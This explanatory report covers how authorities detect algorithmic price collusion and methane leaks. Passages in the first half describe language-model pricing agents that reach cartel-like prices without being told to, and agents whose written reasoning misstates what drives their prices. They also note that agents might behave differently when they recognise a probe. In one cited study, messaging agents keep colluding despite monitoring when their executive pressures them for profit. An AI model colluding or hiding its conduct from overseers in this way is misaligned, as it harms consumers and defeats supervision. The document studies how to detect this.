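A deviation test checks for punishment directly. In their 2020 experiment with Q-learning programs, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and watched how the other responded. Tran and Yu adapted the method in October 2026 for agents built on language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next.

The researchers copy a running market, lower one seller's price in the copy for a single period, and then let both versions continue with the same random draws. Any later difference should come from the cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. To count as punishment, the response must be larger than that of a seller maximising its current profit, and the cut must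 not be profitable for the seller that made it.

The test worked on programs known to punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu told a language model to respond to any cut with a period at the competitive price, its response was 1.72 and the cut lost money. Their Q-learning programs, playing Calvano's game, reached a profit-gain index of 0.86. They responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, which also made the original cut unprofitable. Economists still disagree about whether such programs have learned to punish, and several later papers attribute the high prices to the way the programs learn.

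Tran and Yu's most useful result for supervisors comes from two pairs of small language models trained by reinforcement learning, which has a model practise and reinforces the choices that earned more. Both pairs charged twice their cost and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an authority looking at prices and profits could not have told the pairs apart.

Only the second of the two pairs of models was enforcing its high prices. The models in the first pair were trained against a rival that copied their last price. They learned not to undercut because it led to lower prices, but they never needed to punish a rival for doing it. When two copies of this model met, neither responded to a 10% cut, and the seller that made the cut gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. The models in the second pair were trained against a rival that often undercut them, and they learned to match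 its cuts. When one copy cut its price by 10%, the other matched the full cut, and the first lost 0.18 of a period's competitive profit.

Even this enforcement was weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made a 10% cut unprofitable. None of the models learned without help to start the price war that would have deterred the frequent undercutter. They had chosen it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses. The models did learn it when the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten during training, but most of the resulting pairs used it only in situations like those in training. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what a much larger model would learn with more practice.

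The test can miss a program that punishes only large or repeated price cuts. It also requires a copy of the market and of every agent in it, which a supervisor is unlikely to have. Tran and Yu suggest auditing a deployed agent in a replica of its market, or comparing real price cuts across similar markets, though the results would be less precise. Lee and Park warn that an agent might behave differently if it recognises a probe.

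### High prices that nobody enforces

Programs can also reach cartel-like results through shared habits or mistakes. Tran and Yu found several cases by changing conditions that should not affect real collusion. In one check, they multiplied all prices and costs by ten, as if switching to a smaller currency unit. Collusive sellers would also multiply their prices by ten, so the price index would stay the same. The index changed for six of the seven language-model set-ups. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, which suggests that the size of the numbers in its prompt influenced its pricing.

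Trading algorithms can make a similar mistake. Tran and Yu simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. The more each one trades, the more the price moves against all of them, so a cartel of these traders would hold back. Q-learning traders did hold back, ending up 86% of the way from competition to a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more, the others did not react, and its profit rose. The programs had held back because random noise during training made some large orders look unprofitable, and they stopped trying them. A version that counted only current-period profit held back even more, although future punishment could not have influenced it.

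This difference affects the remedy. If programs hold prices up with threats, an authority could try to weaken the threats, for instance by limiting how quickly a program may react to a rival's price. If all the sellers' programs have learned the same faulty strategy, correcting the training of one may be enough, since it can then undercut the others without a response. Training can also penalize high prices. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Q-learning programs lost reward when they priced above the market average, and collusion fell close to zero as the penalty increased. Unlike a fine, such a penalty acts on the program directly, although someone at the firm would still have to add it.

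### Regret audits

A regret audit tests whether a seller could have earned more by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the earlier example, a seller charging 1.92 earned 338 per period but could have earned 410 by charging 1.66, so its regret is 72 per period. At the competitive price of 1.47, its regret is zero because no other price would have earned more.

The simplest measure of regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole record. Calibrated regret is stricter. It takes all the periods in which the seller charged a particular price, finds the best replacement for that price, and repeats this for every price the seller used. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the stricter measure is necessary because a rival can manipulate an algorithm that meets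 only the simpler standard into charging more than the competitive price.

The audit relies on the seller's own data, so the authority doesn't need records from rivals or the program's code. But the data must show what would have happened at other prices. A seller that has always charged 1.92 has no record of how many customers it would have had at 1.66. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline, Long and Zhang, would therefore require algorithms to collect enough data for the audit. It proves that a low-regret algorithm can be modified to do so while losing only a little profit and time.

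The authority then chooses a regret threshold and an acceptable error rate, such as 10 per period and 5%. With those settings, a seller with adequate data and true regret of 10 or less will pass at least 95% of the time, so as many as 50 out of 1,000 such innocent sellers could fail. A seller whose plausible regret, judged from its data, is 20 or more will fail at least 95% of the time. There is no guarantee between those two figures. A seller with too little data may fail however it behaved.

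Hartline and colleagues suggest that the audit could support a per se rule, under which failing would itself be a violation and an authority would not need to prove an agreement or a threat. The rule would cover both of Tran and Yu's high-priced pairs, since a seller in either could have gained from a lower price if its rival had not reacted. It would also cover sellers that are bad at pricing. Before training, one of Tran and Yu's models charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit, so its regret would have been very high.

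Hartline and colleagues show that sellers can also cheat the audit by overstating their costs. In the two-seller market, 1.92 would be a seller's best price if each unit cost it about 1.53. Two firms could therefore set the cost in their programs to 1.53, let the programs compete without colluding, and end up at the monopoly price with no apparent regret. An auditor would have to check the stated costs against invoices or accounts.

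### What agents write and what they do

Unlike Q-learning programs, language-model agents can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which gives supervisors another kind of evidence. Lee and Park tested whether a supervisor could rely on it. They had nine models set prices over 300 rounds without instructing them to collude. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a profit-gain index of 0.98, GPT-5 reached 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.37. With three sellers, their scores fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19, respectively. Most of the smaller open models scored below zero, and Llama-3.1 8B scored −2.20 with two sellers, meaning it lost money.

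Lee and Park then compared the factors named in each model's explanations of its prices with the factors that statistically predicted those prices. GPT-5's explanations were the most accurate of the nine models', yet it charged more than the competitive price. A supervisor who investigated only agents with misleading explanations would have missed it. Across the models, the accuracy of explanations had no significant relationship with collusion, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

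Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate about what influenced its prices, but when it wrote that it intended to cooperate, it did charge cooperative prices, so someone reading its reasoning could have noticed. The claim in Lee and Park's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion therefore goes further than their results. The results better support their narrower conclusion that reading the reasoning isn't enough by itself and supervisors still have to examine the prices.

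An agent's written reasoning can also raise false alarms. In Tran and Yu's tests, several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them retaliated. GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46% of its responses and was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents to punish a price cut, matching a 10% cut in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

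Agents that can send each other messages may collude more openly. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In most sessions, sellers could message each other once per round. Another model read the sellers' private reasoning and scored how much they were trying to coordinate.

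| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure for profit | 96.16 | 450 |

Messages clearly increased the sellers' attempts to coordinate and the prices they asked for. The effect on trade prices was less certain, because the error ranges overlap. When the sellers could communicate, they held out for higher prices, many buyers refused to pay, and the sellers earned less in total. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade suggests roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

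In the oversight condition, Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke their licences for collusion. A separate model scored the messages, and a top score for collusion led to a limit of five characters per message. Oversight reduced coordination and lowered prices, but it made almost no difference when the sellers had also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their margins were too low. If real agents behave similarly, a supervisor should see the instructions that a firm gives its agent as well as the agent's messages.

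### What competition law can reach

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, so it may not cover programs that independently learn to keep prices high. It can apply to firms that share data or rely on the same supplier to set their prices. The leading example is the litigation over RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) describes the Justice Department's lawsuit as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

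The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to their competitors. Its other main allegation is that each landlord, by agreeing to use the software as RealPage designed it, agreed with RealPage to align its pricing. Investigators can find evidence for both allegations in contracts, data flows and code, without having to show that one landlord's program punished another's.

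RealPage settled with the U.S. Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) generally bars RealPage's software from using other landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A limit on how far the recommended rent can change in a day must apply equally to increases and decreases. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. WSOC-TV reported in 2026 that a North Carolina judge had approved the settlement. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the approval to 18 May, although its summary calls the approval preliminary.

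In July 2026 the department proposed a similar settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The settlement would let officials inspect the code of the company's own pricing software and documents on how the software is trained. This access would make the tests described above easier to run, but it would come only after a lawsuit and would cover a single firm.

Renters have also sued, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because of these settlements, the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). RealPage argues that its settlement with the Department of Justice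 leaves nothing to decide in a group of states' antitrust claims, which the states dispute (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District of Columbia's own case (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

The federal settlements leave landlords free to use pricing algorithms trained on their own data. If those algorithms learned independently to keep rents high, landlords could comply with every restriction on shared data while renters still paid too much. New York passed a broader law that bans building owners from using such software to set residential rents. Enforcing this ban requires evidence that a landlord used the software, which is much easier to find than evidence of collusion. But a federal judge in Manhattan has blocked the law for now, according to Law360's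 *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment.

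## What can satellites detect, and how is a detection tied to a facility?

Satellites can find methane leaks by measuring the gas in the air. On a clear day over bright, dry ground, the best instruments can detect a leak of roughly 100 kg an hour from a single facility. They do much worse over sea, snow and cloud, and they record only the gas present when they pass. An image also can't show whether a person or an automated controller opened a valve. To tie the gas to a firm, investigators need maps, ownership records and often the operator's account.

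Methane has caused about 30% of global warming since pre-industrial times, according to *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites estimates that the largest 10% of oil and gas facilities produce about 40% of the sector's emissions. Satellite programmes therefore concentrate on super-emitters, single sources that release methane at a very high rate, although each programme sets its own threshold.

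### How methane shows up in sunlight

Most methane satellites measure sunlight that has passed down through the air and reflected off the ground back up to the sensor. Methane absorbs some infrared wavelengths and barely affects neighbouring ones, so extra methane darkens the image only at the wavelengths it absorbs. The darkening is slight because the column of air above one square metre of ground normally holds about 11 g of methane, and a large leak may add only 1% to that.

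Imaging spectrometers split the light into many narrow bands. A program compares each pixel's spectrum with methane's absorption pattern to estimate the excess gas. Sentinel-2 and Landsat, European and American satellites built to photograph land, have only two bands useful for detecting methane, at about 1,610 and 2,190 nanometres. Methane absorbs more in the second. If a patch of desert looks 4% darker than last month at 2,190 nanometres but unchanged at 1,610, methane is a likely cause. Wet soil would usually darken both bands.

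Smoke, thin cloud, a change in the ground between two images, and some minerals that absorb light at similar wavelengths to the gas can all produce a false plume. Analysts therefore check whether the plume's shape follows the wind and whether it matches a road or rock formation visible in an ordinary photograph.

### Wide-area mappers and point-source imagers

Satellites that cover large areas usually capture less detail, so monitoring programmes combine two types. They use wide-area mappers to find regions with too much methane, and point-source imagers to look for the facility responsible.

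| Instrument | Pixel size | Width of image | Return to the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 7 × 5.5 km | Very wide | Daily |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | 290 km | Every two days, together with Landsat |
| EMIT | 60 m | 75 km | Irregular |
| Tanager-1 | 30 m | 20 km | About weekly |
| GHGSat (16 satellites) | 25 m | 12 km | Every one to two days |

The last two return times come from a test site in Arizona, and other places may get fewer visits. One TROPOMI pixel covers as much ground as about 43,000 pixels 30 m wide. An oil field with dozens of operators can fit inside it, so TROPOMI can detect emissions from the field without identifying the operator responsible. According to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), mappers can detect very large plumes of more than 10,000 kg an hour. Current satellites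 can measure emissions as low as about 100 kg an hour at single facilities.

Some instruments fall in between. MethaneSAT, which operated from March 2024 until its operators lost contact in June 2025, covered strips 200 km wide with pixels of 100 × 400 m. In *Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT*, Guanter, Roger and colleagues (2026) estimated that it could detect sources emitting about 500 kg of methane an hour in the best conditions and 1,300 kg an hour on average. *Daily detection and quantification of methane leaks using Sentinel-3* (2022) tested Sentinel-3, which has 500 m pixels, at three sites with persistent leaks. The satellite detected only a fraction of the plumes that Sentinel-2 had found there.

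In Guanter and colleagues' simple model of these limits, the smallest detectable emission rises in proportion to wind speed, pixel width and measurement noise. A wind of 4 m/s spreads the gas twice as thinly as one of 2 m/s, so a leak has to be twice as large to stand out. A wider pixel mixes the plume with more clean air. Dark ground reflects less light, which makes the measurement noisier. A detection limit given as a single number therefore applies only to particular weather and a particular surface.

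The best evidence on how often satellites are right comes from a 2025 blind test in the Arizona desert. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that researchers made 481 controlled methane releases as 11 satellites passed overhead, and 15 teams analysed the images without knowing how much gas, if any, had been released. *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (idw, 2026) reports that, in clear weather, instruments built for methane detected 92% to 100% of the plumes, instruments adapted from other uses 62% to 88%, and general land scanners such as Sentinel-2 29% to 37%.

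These results are strong evidence that the sensing method works, but the conditions were favourable because desert is bright and dry and the teams knew where to look. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, the study's supplement, states that the researchers left out TROPOMI because they could not release enough gas for it to detect. The test therefore provides no evidence on the first stage of the search, in which a mapper such as TROPOMI picks out a region.

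### From a plume to an emission rate

An image shows how much gas is in the air, while regulators usually want to know how fast it is escaping. The standard formula, given in *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025), is

Q = U × M / L.

Q is the emission rate, U the effective wind speed, M the excess mass of methane in the plume and L the plume's length. To find M, analysts multiply the excess methane per square metre in each pixel by the pixel's area and add up the results. For example, a plume that covers 4 square kilometres with an average excess of 0.125 g per square metre contains 500 kg of excess methane. The paper defines L as the square root of the plume's area, which is 2,000 m in this example.

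With an effective wind of 3 m/s, the rate is 3 × 500 / 2,000 = 0.75 kg per second, or 2,700 kg an hour. The formula works because the wind takes about 667 seconds to carry gas 2,000 m. The 500 kg in the plume must have escaped during roughly that time, and 500 / 667 is 0.75.

The estimated leak rate is proportional to the effective wind, so an error of one third in the wind causes an error of one third in the rate. If the true wind was 2 m/s, the leak was 1,800 kg an hour, and if it was 4 m/s, the leak was 3,600. If the mass is also uncertain by 20% and the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.33² + 0.20²), or about 39%.

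Few sites have a wind gauge whose data analysts can use, so they generally take the wind speed 10 m above the ground (U₁₀) from a weather model and convert it to U. For the German satellite EnMAP, the paper's conversion is U = 0.37 × U₁₀ + 0.69. An error of 1 m/s in U₁₀ therefore changes U by only 0.37 m/s. In the example, that would shift the estimate by 333 kg an hour, or 12%.

The same error matters more in light winds, so calm weather makes a plume's emission rate harder to measure, even though the plume itself is easier to detect. *HyGAS* (2026) describes an EnMAP image of a landfill in Buenos Aires, taken when the modelled wind was 2.68 m/s, with an assumed error of 1.0 m/s. The conversion above would give an effective wind of 1.68 m/s with an error of 0.37 m/s, or 22%.

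Teams also define the formula's terms differently. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) applies the formula to nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants, but takes L as the plume's longest dimension and uses the 10 m wind without converting it. A plume 5 km long and 0.8 km wide has an L of 2 km under one definition and about 5 km under the other. An inspector who combined one team's length with another's wind could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The nitrous oxide study estimates its uncertainty by repeating the calculation 1,000 times with random changes to the image noise and the wind.

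In the Arizona test, most estimates were within 50% of the true rate, and the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. One image is therefore usually enough to tell a leak of 10,000 kg an hour from one of 1,000. But an estimate of 2,700 kg an hour would be weak evidence that a firm had exceeded a limit of 2,500. Repeated measurements of the same site would help, provided that they are not all too high or all too low.

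### One detection in the UN system

The UN Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses data from 35 satellites to send governments and companies free notices of large leaks. On 7 June 2025, for example, MARS detected methane at Meseta Espinosa, an oil and gas site in Argentina.

The process starts every day at 06:30 GMT, when a program called MARS-S2L automatically scans new Sentinel-2 and Landsat images of about 3,800 monitored sites. It compares each image with the most similar cloud-free one from the previous three months, takes the wind into account, and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume. It flags the image if at least 100 connected pixels, about 0.01 square kilometres, have a probability above 50%.

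At least two experts then review the image independently. They check the wind direction, look for clouds, smoke and misleading ground features, and compare the image with earlier ones of the site. A third analyst must confirm any plume before MARS sends a notice, according to *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025).

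Next, analysts lay the plume over photographs and databases of wells, pipelines and processing plants to look for a facility at the upwind end, and then for the company that operates it. This is the least certain step. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete, current database of who owns these assets, and ownership often changes. MARS therefore names a "potential operator" in its notices and asks the government to check it.

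The notice also gives the coordinates, the time, the estimated rate with its uncertainty, an image of the plume and the number of plumes seen there before. It usually goes out one to seven days after detection. At Meseta Espinosa, the operator traced the gas to a faulty separator, a vessel that separates gas from liquid. Low temperatures had diverted gas into a storage tank, and the operator repaired the equipment on 9 June.

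When an operator says a site isn't theirs, the IEA advises officials to contact other companies nearby and to correct their records once they find the right operator. It also advises operators to search inside the plume and up to 100 m beyond its edges. In a crowded field, that area can contain equipment belonging to several firms.

A confirmed leak may still be lawful. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5,600 notified plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sources. Governments and companies gave feedback on just over 170 of those sources, attributing most plumes to short releases that the operator had permission to make, such as planned work or emergency venting. Companies have an incentive to describe a leak that way, so an authority would need to check their answers against permits and maintenance logs.

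### What the MARS-S2L error rates measure

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues report that MARS-S2L finds 78% of plumes with an 8% false-positive rate at 697 sites that were not in its training data. The test used 15,655 images from 2024, and the published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Analysts verified a plume | Analysts found no plume |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the image | 176 | 1,177 |
| Model did not flag it | 51 | 14,251 |

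The model flagged 78% of the 227 images with verified plumes and 8% of the 15,428 plume-free images, so only 13% of the flagged images contained a plume. That figure is from before anyone reviews the model's output, so it does not describe the notices that governments receive.

"False positive" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of supervision. It means the model flagged an image in which analysts saw no methane. Flagging a permitted release counts as a correct detection, although the release broke no rule.

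The 78% probably overstates the share of actual leaks that the system finds. Analysts can verify a plume only if they can see it in the image, so the calculation leaves out leaks too faint to see. The researchers also discarded images in which cloud, shadow or missing data covered more than half the area.

In controlled releases from 2021 and 2022, where the true emissions were known, the model detected every release above 3,000 kg an hour but only five of the 13 between 750 and 2,000 kg an hour. It raised no false alarms in the six images without a release. The samples are small, but they suggest that a leak's size is a better guide to whether the model will detect it than the headline detection rate.

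Even so, finding 500 plumes without the model would mean looking through about 22 times as many images. The observatory can also make the model stricter by raising the required probability. Across the whole test set, raising it from 50% to 98% cut the false-positive rate from about 8% to 1%, but recall fell from 79% to 58%. The observatory chose the looser setting because analysts can reject a false plume but will probably never look at one the model missed.

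Růžička and colleagues built a similar system for imaging spectrometers. In its first 11 months it processed 25,024 scenes, yielding 2,851 verified leak detections and 834 notices. Some of the leaks probably got no notice because they were at coal mines and landfills, and MARS sent notices only to the oil and gas sector at the time.

### What satellites miss

Small methane leaks are the largest gap in what satellites can detect. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that a leak must reach about 2,460 kg an hour for analysts to have a 90% chance of detecting it with Sentinel-2, or about 2,180 kg an hour with Landsat. More sensitive satellites can find smaller leaks, but they photograph narrow areas and often have to be pointed at a site in advance. More of these satellites are being launched, including the second Tanager satellite on 1 October 2026, according to Pollution Online's *Tanager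 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026). If the largest 10% of facilities produce 40% of emissions, the other 60% comes from smaller facilities, which are individually harder to detect.

Satellites catch short releases only by chance. A satellite that passes every 48 hours has about a 6% chance of catching a single three-hour release that starts at a random time. The sensors also need sunlight, so they miss gas that an operator vents at night. Even a very large release can be brief. In September 2024, MethaneSAT recorded a release of more than 100,000 kg an hour in the Appalachian region of the United States. Guanter and colleagues could not find it in images from a weather satellite that views the area every five to ten minutes, and they concluded that it had been brief.

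For this reason, an operator who inspects a site and finds nothing has not shown that the satellite was wrong. The IEA tells officials that MARS detections "are very rarely wrong", although the observatory that runs MARS helped prepare that guidance. Archived images can help settle a dispute about a persistent source. After a spectrometer detected a leak at Yemen's Kamil field in August 2022, analysts searched Sentinel-2 and Landsat images from before and after that detection and found 130 plumes, the earliest from January 2022.

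Methane from offshore platforms is difficult for satellites to detect because water reflects little infrared light. These platforms account for about 23% of methane from oil and gas production, according to IEA estimates. MARS-S2L's recall offshore was 87%, the highest of any region in the test, but this figure is misleading because only the largest offshore plumes are visible enough for analysts to verify, and those are easy for the model to find.

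Cloud, snow and dark ground cause similar gaps on land. Russia emits an estimated 14.5% of methane from oil and gas production, and Turkmenistan 2.9%. Between January 2024 and February 2026, MARS-S2L detections led to notices about seven plumes in Russia and 1,374 in Turkmenistan. Turkmenistan has many very large leaks, but it is also a bright, dry country where leaks are easy to detect. If a regulator ranked countries or firms by their number of notices, the ranking would partly reflect differences in weather and ground conditions.

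When several operators share a site, investigators may blame the wrong firm even if the satellite measures the gas correctly. If two compressor stations stand 80 m apart, one directly upwind of the other, both will lie within the area the IEA suggests searching. Images taken when the wind blows from another direction can help show which station is leaking, because plumes from one source start at the same point whichever way the wind blows. If the leak lasts only an afternoon, there may be no second image, and an inspector will need the two firms' pressure and maintenance records.

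### Fishing vessels and forests

The same steps apply to other activities that leave a physical trace. Radar is the main tool for detecting fishing vessels. A radar satellite sends out its own microwaves and records the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. Metal ships reflect the microwaves strongly and show up as bright points against dark water in the image.

Many ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A program estimates where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took its image, then matches those positions with the bright points. For example, a ship that reported positions at 10:00 and 10:20 should be about halfway between them at 10:10. A point with no match may be a vessel that has switched off its transmitter, never had to carry one, or reports to its government through a private system.

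In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues applied this method to images from 2017 to 2021 and estimated that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Attribution is harder than with methane because a ship moves and the radar image does not show its name. An authority may need a patrol, a sharper photograph or port records to identify the ship.

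Forest monitoring compares new images of each patch of land with earlier ones. Radar is useful in the tropics because it works through cloud, which can hide the ground for weeks. When trees come down, the radar echo changes, and the system raises an alert if later images confirm the change. *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1* (Reiche et al., 2021) found that about 98% of the system's alerts were correct and that it detected 95% of disturbances of at least 0.2 hectares.

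Here too, a "correct" alert means that the forest had been disturbed, lawfully or not. The authority has to compare the alert's location with maps of land ownership, logging concessions and protected areas, and then check for a permit. An inspector who arrives a month later can still find the stumps, but may be unable to establish who ordered the clearing if land records are missing or disputed.

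## Do satellite alerts change what polluters do?

Satellite alerts have led to repairs, mostly where the operator gains from fixing a leak or a regulator can make it respond. Most UN notices get no answer. The best causal evidence comes from Brazil, where satellite alerts reduced forest clearing because inspectors used them to find and fine the people responsible. However, in both air pollution research and the Volkswagen case, emissions fell when a measurement was due and rose again afterwards.

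### Answers and repairs in the UN system

Governments and companies answered about 12% of the notices that MARS, the UN's methane alert system, sent in 2025, according to the IEA. The response rate depends heavily on whether someone in the country is responsible for handling the notices. By early 2026, 24 countries and nine subnational governments had named a contact point. In countries with a contact point, nearly a third of the leaking sources got a response, and in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen the share was close to 100%. In the 14 countries that had received notices but had no contact point, the share was 2%, and nine of those countries had never answered.

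Without a contact point, the notice goes to the country's permanent representative to the UN Environment Programme, who has to find the right ministry, which then has to find the operator. Naming an official as the contact shortens this process, but governments that do so probably already want to reduce methane, so an appointment in the other 14 countries might change much less than these figures suggest. Lack of technical capacity doesn't explain every low response rate. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that MARS alerted the United States to 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and got a response on only 2% of them. Turkmenistan's response rate was 21%.

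MARS counts a notice as answered when the contact point sends information about the event, even if the information is only that the release was permitted, so an answer does not show that a leak was fixed. An operator may also fix a leak without replying. Analysts therefore keep checking later images of the site. According to Baker, 41 sources in 11 countries have stopped emitting since 2023, six of them in 2026. Together the 41 had released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane.

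MARS has sent notices about more than 1,500 oil and gas sources, so the 41 that stopped are roughly 3%. That share understates the system's success, because many of the other sources were brief releases that needed no repair. But some of the 41 may have stopped without a notice. The largest source to stop in 2026 was a flare in Iraq, which stopped after operators moved gas production to a newer facility. They may have planned the move before any notice arrived. To measure the effect of the notices, researchers would need a comparison group of similar sources whose operators received none.

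The IEA has proposed a timetable for governments. For the most urgent leaks, officials would pass the notice to the operator within 48 hours. The operator would then have ten days to find the source and either repair it or produce a plan. Officials would have ten days to verify the operator's answer and eight more to record the case, for a total of 30 days. The least urgent leaks would get 90 days. The timetable is not binding, and the IEA advises governments to give their officials legal authority to demand a response.

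### California's notices to operators

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces the state's methane rules and also buys the satellite data. Planet Labs operates the Tanager-1 satellite, Carbon Mapper finds the plumes and estimates their size, and CARB contacts the facilities' operators. Phillips, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, describe a partly automated system in which staff match each plume to a facility and email the operator within days. The email includes a form for that type of site, which asks whether the release was an unintended leak, a temporary event or part of the normal process, which component it came from, and what the operator did about it. CARB uses the answers to close individual cases and to learn which equipment fails most often.

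California already required oil and gas operators to inspect their equipment every quarter and repair above-ground leaks, according to CARB's *California's methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks*. Amendments adopted in 2023 also require operators to inspect their sites after CARB notifies them of a plume, and to report the result. CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project* says that officials can use the satellite data to enforce the oil and gas regulation, and that a similar change for landfills is under consideration. Where no such rule applies, CARB relies on operators' cooperation.

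In the first months of California's satellite methane project, from May 2025, operators fixed ten large oil and gas leaks. One operator, in Kern County, repaired failing equipment within 24 hours of being notified. By the end of the year the satellite had completed 83 successful scans covering about 110,000 square kilometres, or about a quarter of the state's area if none overlapped. CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that the project had saved more than $800,000 worth of natural gas and avoided more than $3 million in climate damage.

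These estimates come from the agency that runs the project, but they help explain why a notice is sometimes enough. The saved gas accounts for about a fifth of the combined benefit of about $3.8 million. If a repair costs $20,000 and the leak is wasting $50,000 worth of gas, the operator will want to fix it as soon as it finds out. If the gas is worth only $5,000, the operator loses money on the repair even when the public gains far more than $20,000, so it will probably need a legal obligation as well as a notice.

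### The US Super Emitter Program

The federal Super Emitter Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created in its 2024 methane rule, would extend this kind of obligation to oil and gas sites across the country. The EPA would certify outside organisations, such as satellite companies and non-profit groups, to report leaks of at least 100 kg an hour, instead of buying data. It would check each report and pass it to the operator, who would then have five days to start investigating and 15 days to report back.

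EPA's interim rule, *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025), postponed several parts of the 2024 rule, and the agency confirmed the changes that December. The final rule (Federal Register, 2025) sets the Super Emitter Program's new start date as 22 January 2027. On 27 October 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish the programme and the requirement that states set up their own versions.

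The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026) lists two days of public hearings in November, and the agency has since extended the comment deadline to 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). The new deadline is 35 days before the programme's start date. If the EPA neither finishes the repeal nor postpones the programme again by the start date, the programme will formally take effect. The agency would still decide whom to certify and which detection methods to approve, so alerts would not necessarily follow.

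The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites unspecified legal concerns and questions whether the programme is necessary, arguing that operators already get timely information about large leaks by other means. In the 2025 rule, the agency also mentioned unanticipated difficulties in running a new kind of programme and noted that anyone can still send it information about a leak. The EPA expects the whole proposal to save $45 billion, but this figure also covers looser requirements for small wells and flaring. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, welcomed the proposal as more workable.

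Opponents of the 2025 delay told the EPA that it would increase pollution, and that the agency had relied on speculation and isolated incidents instead of data showing that the programme could not work. The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi argues in NPR's *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026) that the government will find it harder to spot large leaks without outside reports. Jon Goldstein of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, adds that companies can sell the gas they capture, which offsets much of the cost of the rules.

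The low US response to MARS counts against the EPA's claim that voluntary information is enough. American operators may have repaired some of those 350 sources without replying, but outsiders can't easily tell as long as operators have no duty to report. The EPA also said it could not estimate how much pollution the delay would cause because it lacked leak data, which the programme would have collected. The practical difficulties may be real, however, since each report sent to the wrong operator would force that company to investigate.

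### The EU's rules for imported fuel

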